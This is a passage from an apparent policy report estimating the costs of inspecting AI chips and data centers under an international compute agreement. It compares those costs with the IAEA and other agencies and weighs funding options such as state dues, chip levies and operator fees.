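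Grunewald's audits would cost about $44 million (38 million euros) a year for 17.5 million chips. Middle coverage costs more than 11 times as much, despite involving 4,000 visits a year compared with Grunewald's 14,700, because each visit costs far more. Grunewald's figures imply about $3,000 per audit, roughly half the direct cost of one IAEA field day. Each visit under middle coverage takes nine field days and costs about 110,000 euros, including its share of headquarters costs.

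A $3,000 audit is plausible when the customer wants to keep buying chips. A local auditor could visit a commercial data center, count the servers and examine a few of them in a day or so. Grunewald calls the figure an upper bound, because competing auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods. That price seems less plausible for a rival government's most valuable data center, where inspectors would have to travel in teams, accept escorts and look for sophisticated replicas. Grunewald also gives the cost as 0.005% of the chips' purchase value, which implies a price of about $50,000 per chip. At $30,000 per chip, the share would still be only about 0.008%.

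The Congressional Budget Office's figure is lower still because it counts only some of the government's work. The ten employees would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. They wouldn't have to visit every data center that received American chips. The $12 million leaves out nearly all of the expense of securing exported chips.

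The CNAS program is cheap for a different reason, since it relies mostly on mailed chips. Its 33 employees would cost about $8 million a year at the rate the budget office uses for BIS.

The published estimates are for different jobs, so they conflict less than they first appear to. The estimates that cover the most work come closest to the cost of the IAEA.

### Comparison with agencies that already exist

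Narrow coverage would cost about as much as nuclear verification does now, and middle coverage about two and a half times as much. The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. At the salaries they report, the inspectors' pay totals $8 million to $13 million a year. Narrow coverage would need nearly three times as many inspectors as the OPCW has, and middle coverage about seven times as many.

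The nuclear test-ban organization, the CTBTO, relies mainly on sensors. Its network has 337 facilities, more than three times the number of sites under narrow coverage and about a third of the number under middle coverage. This is a precedent for maintaining monitoring equipment at a few hundred places around the world. It is a weaker precedent for visits, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force, and Baker wrote in 2023 that it was not on track to do so. The sensors detect explosions from a distance, which is easier to negotiate than installing cameras inside someone else's data center.

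BIS is the most relevant comparison for chips. CSIS describes an agency with fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million a year, but its funding has grown since then, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. The inspectorate alone would cost about $200 million for narrow coverage, as much as BIS's entire budget when CSIS was writing, and about $505 million for middle coverage, more than the 2027 request. BIS also has to enforce controls on hundreds of other technologies, so it could spend far less than its full budget on chips.

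Smaller increases could still make a difference at BIS. Grunewald reports that it has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* recommends an extra $25 million a year for analysis, close to the 18 million euros ($21 million) estimated here for finding undeclared data centers. CSIS points out that better analysis would give agents more suspicious companies to visit. BIS analysts already find more candidates for inspection than its staff can handle.

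With enforcement weak, smugglers had moved an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's model (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). At $30,000 each, these would be worth about $20 billion, and they could support about 200 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^25 operations each. Nobody knows how much of this smuggling an inspectorate would have prevented, but one that cost a few hundred million dollars a year could miss most of the smuggled chips and still stop a trade worth several times its budget.

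### Comparison with what the industry spends

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That is about 3,700 times the IAEA's regular verification budget, though actual spending could differ and some of the money goes to things other than AI.

Checking location at middle coverage would cost about $520 million a year, or only 0.07% of what the four companies planned to invest. Checking both location and use, without network recorders, would cost the full 2.2 billion euros, or about 0.35% of the planned investment.

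The comparison shows that the industry could afford verification, but it doesn't show that companies or governments would agree to it. They care about how a system would affect them as well as its price, and they may oppose paying even a small percentage if it amounts to a lot of money. One percent of $725 billion is about $7 billion, enough to run nuclear verification for more than 35 years.

The $7 billion is also what the industry would lose if verification idled 1% of the capacity bought with that money. This is more than the $2.1 billion a year that idling 1% of today's chips would cost, because it includes buildings, land and power equipment as well as chips, and because it counts the whole purchase at once instead of spreading it over five years. Spread that way, the loss on one year's investment would be about $1.5 billion a year. But if the companies kept investing at the 2026 rate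 for five years and their equipment lasted that long, they would lose the full $7 billion every year.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from middle coverage and changes one input at a time. The ranges are judgments about what is plausible, except for the module's upper price, which is the price assumed earlier for a tamper-resistant case around the server.

| Input | Range | Location only (million euros a year) | Location and use (million euros a year) |
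|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | – | 455 | 2,220 |
| Cost of a field day | 8,000–16,000 euros | 305–590 | 2,070–2,355 |
| Field days per year | 18,000–72,000 | 235–895 | 2,000–2,660 |
| Security module per chip | $5–$250 | 455 | 1,830–3,960 |
| Capacity lost | 0.1–5% | 455 | 1,025–7,540 |

The main uncertainty for location is how much time inspectors would spend at sites. Negotiators would largely decide this by choosing which sites to cover and how often to visit. An agency could start with fewer visits and add more if needed.

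Once verification covers how chips are used, lost capacity matters more than everything else. Under middle coverage, losing 0.33% of capacity, equivalent to switching the chips off for 29 hours a year, would cost as much as the entire inspectorate. If an H100-equivalent were worth $15,000 instead of $30,000, the starting total would fall from €2,220 million to about €1,555 million.

Inspections alone would waste very little capacity. If inspectors at the imagined data center with 20,000 H100s checked chips in 60 servers on each of two visits a year, and each server was off for an hour, the site would lose 960 chip-hours out of about 175 million, worth less than $1,000. Baker far more pessimistically assumes that each chip examined puts 100 out of use for a day. That still implies a loss of only 0.006% of capacity, or about $13 million a year for the world's current stock.

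A loss close to 1% would therefore have to come from continuous monitoring. Making calculations give identical results every time they are run could slow every chip all year. Reserving 200 of every 20,000 chips to rerun selected work would take 1% of capacity without slowing the others. Either method could cost hundreds of times as much as opening servers during visits.

Rerunning the work at a shared facility might be cheaper. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified and that can run private computations. If it reran one server-hour in every 2,880, the rate calculated earlier for a well-disguised training run, it would need about 12,000 H100-equivalents to cover the whole world. The chips would cost about $365 million, or 63 million euros a year over five years, compared with 1,330 million euros a year for setting aside 1% at every site under middle coverage.

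The drawback is that operators would presumably have to send confidential data to the shared facility. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* requires such data to stay in the monitored building, even when encrypted. Operators might prefer to give up more chips to keep their data there.

### The case that verification is cheap

The case for low costs rests on the value of the chips. Spending a few dollars a year to audit a $30,000 chip is easy to justify, as is a permanent team at a site with a million of them. Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample, and most of the equipment already exists. The IAEA covers more than 1,400 sites with fewer than 300 regular inspectors.

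Nuclear operators already accept interruptions for inspections. If Baker is right that the average facility loses two days of production a year to them, the loss is about 0.5%, not far from the 1% assumed for chips. The comparison is rough because the two days are assumed, not measured, and because a nuclear plant may be able to schedule an inspection for when it is already shut down, whereas chips would run slower all year.

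This case is persuasive for locating chips. Even with twice as many field days, middle coverage would cost less than a billion euros a year, or about 0.14% of the four companies' planned investment. It is hard to find a plausible assumption that would make the cost of counting chips the main reason to reject an agreement.

### The case that it is not

The first problem with the optimistic case is that it may estimate the cost of the wrong task. If an agreement limits training, the cheap part of the system could work perfectly and somebody could still train a prohibited model at an inspected site.

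Some methods of checking use would also prevent legitimate work, and the cost table doesn't include that loss. One such method limits how quickly data can move between groups of chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. They could still answer text requests, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a model. The hardware would probably be cheap because engineers could adapt existing equipment. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the limits might require a costly block on image generation and other services that send a lot of data. Companies that sell those services could lose far more in revenue than the equipment costs.

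Protecting the monitoring equipment might also be expensive if cameras and sensors were not enough and guards were needed. Staffing one guard post day and night at each of 1,000 sites would cost about 730 million euros a year at the IAEA's average staff cost, which is more than the whole inspectorate costs. Local guards would be cheaper, but the other side might not trust them.

A yearly budget also leaves out the cost of delays. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100 MW data center in the United States a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. If the loss is proportional to the delay, each day costs about $1.4 million. Waiting a day and a half for inspectors to approve the building would then cost its owner as much as a year of monthly inspections costs the inspectorate. If verification delayed 50 such data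 centers by a month each, the owners would lose about $2 billion.

An agency could avoid most of these delays by inspecting a site while the operator was still installing chips, or by letting the site open before the checks were complete. This would be harder with monitoring equipment inside the racks, which has to be in place before the chips start running for the record to have no gaps.

### Where the two sides disagree

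People who expect verification to be cheap usually have large data centers in mind, while those who expect it to be expensive assume a violator will use small ones. MIRI argues that monitoring only the largest sites would encourage cheaters to spread training across many smaller ones. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a violator would lose little efficiency this way, so their proposals have to cover small data centers too. If that assumption is right, negotiators would need something close to wide coverage, and perhaps a much lower threshold. The inspectorate's cost would depend on how far below 10,000 sites' worth of chips negotiators had to go. If long-distance training remains inefficient, a few hundred sites might be enough.

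The two sides also assume different opponents. A BIS auditor has to catch smugglers who want to make money and will probably give up if the risk is too high. An inspectorate checking a great power has to consider whether the government, the operator and the chip maker are all helping to deceive it. Baker and colleagues warn that in that case some chips might need replacing because their security features are too weak. Replacing 1% of the world's 35 million H100-equivalents would cost about $10 billion, as much as 20 years of location checks under middle coverage.

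The remaining disagreement is about overhead, meaning how much a feature would slow the chips. Under middle coverage, a 0.01% slowdown would cost about 13 million euros a year, and a 5% slowdown would cost 6.7 billion. A trial on a working cluster could settle the disagreement long before any government signed a treaty.

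## Deciding who pays and how the budget keeps up with growth

An inspectorate with middle coverage (1,000 sites) would need about 440 million euros a year, not counting the cost of chip features. The obvious way to raise the money is to charge governments yearly dues, as the IAEA does, but many IAEA members now pay late.

### How the IAEA raises its money

The dues, called assessed contributions, pay for the IAEA's regular budget. Voluntary contributions, often for projects that donors favor, made up 34.7% of the agency's total revenue of 708.2 million euros in 2025, according to the Group of 77 (2026).

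IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains how the agency calculates each state's dues for 2026:

1. It divides the budget into 172.4 million euros for safeguards and 266.6 million for everything else.
2. It takes each state's share of the United Nations budget and adjusts it, mainly because the two organizations have different members. The result is the state's base rate. The largest contributor's base rate is 25%, compared with 22% at the UN.
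3. Every state pays its base rate towards the costs other than safeguards.
4. For safeguards, some poorer states pay less than their base rate, and 32 richer states make up the difference.

The IAEA calls this discount "shielding" and has been phasing it out since 2006. It still lists 122 of its 180 members as shielded, but only states in the last of four categories still pay less than the base rate, and they pay 88% of it. A state in that category with a base rate of 1% would pay about 1.52 million euros towards safeguards in 2026 instead of 1.72 million.

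### A frozen budget and late payments

The IAEA originally proposed raising its budget by 3.8% a year in 2026 and 2027 to keep up with prices. Member states agreed only to keep it at the 2025 level, which the IAEA says removed 51.0 million euros from its plans over the two years. If prices rise by 3.8% a year, the 171.4 million euros budgeted for verification will buy about as much in 2027 as 159 million euros did in 2025.

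The draft budget for 2027 keeps the freeze. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, was due to make the final decision in September 2026. A larger budget was unlikely by then, because the EU had backed the draft despite warning that repeated freezes were real cuts and could not continue indefinitely. The Group of 77 asked that the draft not set a precedent.

Late payments are a more immediate problem. Members owed the regular budget 124.2 million euros, equal to nearly a third of all dues for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). In June 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*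 (2026).

The crisis was still going on in September. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and Tilemann blame late payments by the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the budget. In an earlier crisis, members owed the agency more than 200 million euros and Grossi warned that within a month he would be unable to pay salaries, according to NEI Magazine.

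The IAEA has a reserve, the Working Capital Fund, for when dues arrive late. The EU supports a proposal to increase it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about 37 million euros. That would cover one month's spending, but the unpaid dues equal more than three months'.

### What a freeze would do to chip inspections

A frozen budget would be a much bigger problem for a compute inspectorate, because the number of chips is growing far faster than prices. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table shows the effect of freezing the budget for three years at 440 million euros, which initially covers 35 million H100-equivalents at 12.57 euros each. The last column also assumes that prices rise by 3.8% a year.

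| Yearly growth of the stock | H100-equivalents after three years | Spending on each | Spending on each, in today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 million | €12.57 | €11.24 |
| Doubling | 280 million | €1.57 | €1.41 |
| 3.3 times | 1,260 million | €0.35 | €0.31 |

At the recent growth rate, spending per H100-equivalent would fall by about 97%. Growth will probably slow before then, because at 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the stock in the last row would need about 1,260 gigawatts, more than twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but probably not by enough to sustain that growth. Even if the stock only doubled each year, spending per H100-equivalent would fall by almost 90%.

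Spending per chip exaggerates the damage from a flat budget, because inspectors check samples and a site with twice as many chips does not need twice as many visits. If the agency inspected only the 1,000 largest sites, inflation would reduce its 36,000 field days to about 32,200 after three years. But the sites it left out would grow, and if they tripled in size each year, the largest would go from 2,900 H100-equivalents to about 78,000 in those three years. That is more than twice as many as it takes to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

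The alternative is to keep the threshold at 3,200 H100-equivalents and inspect every site above it. Under the same growth assumption, the number of these sites would rise from about 900 to 4,900 in two years. A frozen budget would then pay for about seven field days a year at each site, instead of the 36 planned for middle coverage. Keeping all 36 days would cost about 2.2 billion euros a year.

An agreement could therefore include a formula that raises the budget with the number of sites. The IAEA's experience suggests that a formula alone is not enough, because the agency's members chose not to apply an agreed method for adjusting its budget for price changes. A stronger rule would make the increase automatic unless a large majority voted against it.

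### Four ways to raise 440 million euros

The table shows the charge needed under each of four ways of paying. The amounts are calculated from the estimates of chips, sites and costs used so far.

| Who pays | Charge needed | What happens as the chip stock grows |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | €110 million a year from a state with a 25% share | Income stays the same unless members agree to pay more |
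| Buyers of new chips | €44 per chip, on 10 million chips a year | Income rises and falls with sales |
| Data-center operators | €440,000 a year per site, or €17 per H100-equivalent | Income rises with the number of sites or chips |
| States that host inspections | About €340 million a year from the United States and €48 million from China | The bill rises with the number of visits |

State contributions would be the simplest funding source to arrange, since negotiators could copy the IAEA's scale for dividing costs among its members. Under that scale, the United States would owe about 110 million euros and China about 88 million.

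The two states with the most reason to obstruct inspections would pay for nearly half of them, and either could withhold its share. If the United States paid nothing and the agency cut the full amount from its field work, which has direct costs of about 180 million euros, inspectors would have to cancel about 60% of their visits.

This happens often enough at other organizations to be a serious risk. By the end of August 2026, the United States had paid none of its 22% share of that year's dues at the UN's food agency, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). China had paid most of its dues there. But at the nuclear test-ban organization, China had paid only part of its 2026 dues by early August, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026).

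The largest unpaid bill is owed to the UN itself. According to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026), the Trump administration told Congress in August that it planned to pay $725 million, and the UN puts the American debt at about $4 billion. American officials say the debt is much smaller. In TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, Grossi called dues an obligation but said he did not find it illogical for a government to withhold money from an organization whose direction it disliked. He added that no other large contributor had offered to cover the gap.

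The IAEA's only sanction for late payment is to remove the vote of a member more than two years behind. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to prevent long defaults, but a state with a 25% share could still owe half of the agency's annual budget without losing its vote. In a compute agreement, the parties could treat prolonged non-payment as a violation, just like refusing to admit inspectors.

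Voluntary contributions would not solve the problem. Carlson and Tilemann warn that these contributions can give donors too much influence over the IAEA's priorities. The risk would be worse for a compute inspectorate if the donors were AI companies that wanted fewer visits or looser standards.

State contributions also raise the question of why countries without large data centers should pay. A discount like the IAEA's could help, though it would shift more of the cost to the states whose refusal to pay would hurt the budget most. Countries without large data centers might also want something in return. The IAEA expects to have 129.1 million euros in 2026 for technical cooperation, which helps members use nuclear technology for purposes such as medicine and farming. That is three-quarters of what it spends on verification. A compute agency that offered similar help with AI would need a much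 larger budget than its inspections require.

A levy on new chips would add about $51 to the price of a $30,000 chip, or 0.17%. Few buyers would smuggle chips to avoid a charge that small. The levy would be easy to collect because only a handful of companies make AI chips, but it would have to apply to production as well as sales, since Google and Amazon use many of their own chips.

The United States has used a similar levy to fund a permanent disposal site for nuclear waste. From 1983, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, which eventually raised about $750 million a year. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014, after a court found no valid basis for charging it while plans for the site were stalled. A chip levy could also fail to fund its purpose if national governments collected it, because they could keep the money.

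Companies could instead pay the agency directly. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, already collect money this way. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year contribute in proportion to the amount they receive. But the funds rely on governments to report who received the oil, so a government can shield its companies from the bill by failing to report. A compute agency would have the same problem with any chip maker whose government did not cooperate.

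The income would also be unstable. If sales fell from 10 million chips to 5 million, the agency would lose 220 million euros a year, even though the chips already in use would still need inspecting. If sales grew quickly, a fixed levy would raise more than the agency needed. A better approach would be to set the rate each year from the approved budget and expected sales, and to save any surplus for years when sales fall short.

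**Fees from operators** would make the inspected companies cover the cost. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, to recover nearly all of its budget this way. In recent years companies have paid roughly $5 million a year for each operating power reactor, plus around $300 an hour for the commission's work on individual plants.

The design of the fee matters more for data centers because their sizes vary so much. A flat fee of 440,000 euros would be trivial for Colossus 2, but for a site with 2,900 H100-equivalents it would equal about 0.6% of the chips' value every year. It would also give operators near the threshold a reason to split their sites or stay just below it. A fee of 17 euros per H100-equivalent would cost the small site about 50,000 euros and Colossus 2 about 25 million euros.

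Scaling the fee with compute would make the agency depend on a few companies. If the five largest owners held the same share of compute at covered sites as they do worldwide, they would provide about 310 million of the 440 million euros. Google alone would pay about as much as the largest member state. The American regulator can tolerate such dependence because Congress sets its budget and companies need its license to operate. An international agency would need governments to enforce its bills, so a government that wanted to weaken inspections could let its companies stop paying.

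**Charging the host state** has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country with chemical weapons has to pay for verification of their storage and destruction, unless the treaty organization's executive council decides otherwise. The IAEA mostly doesn't charge states for inspecting them, and it recovers less than 1% of its verification budget under safeguards agreements.

If countries paid in proportion to their computing power, the United States would pay most of the bill for chips. It has about 78% of the computing power in Epoch's sample of AI clusters. China has about 11%, though that figure is probably too low. With these shares, the United States would pay about three times as much as under the IAEA's scale, while China would pay little more than half its IAEA share. The United States would probably reject this, or demand a higher threshold and fewer visits to reduce its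 bill.

Countries without large data centers could join almost for free, which would encourage participation. Under a compromise, hosts would pay only the 180 million euros of direct field costs, and all members would share the remaining 260 million. The United States would then pay about 205 million euros a year. But a government could still stop inspections on its own territory by refusing to pay for them.

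### Combining state dues with a levy

A levy that chip makers pay directly to the agency seems the best way for the budget to keep up with growth, but it could not fund the first year or two, before the agency had a working system to collect it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the international seabed, covers a similar gap by having its members pay its administrative costs until it has enough income from other sources, with no state's share above 22% (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

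A compute agency could start the same way, with states paying the roughly 175 million euros that narrow coverage needs. A levy of about 27 euros per chip could later pay for the expansion to middle coverage. If a state with a 25% share then withheld its dues, the agency would lose about 44 million euros, or 10% of its budget, instead of the 110 million it would lose if dues funded the whole budget. A reserve of five or six weeks' spending would cover a year of that smaller loss.
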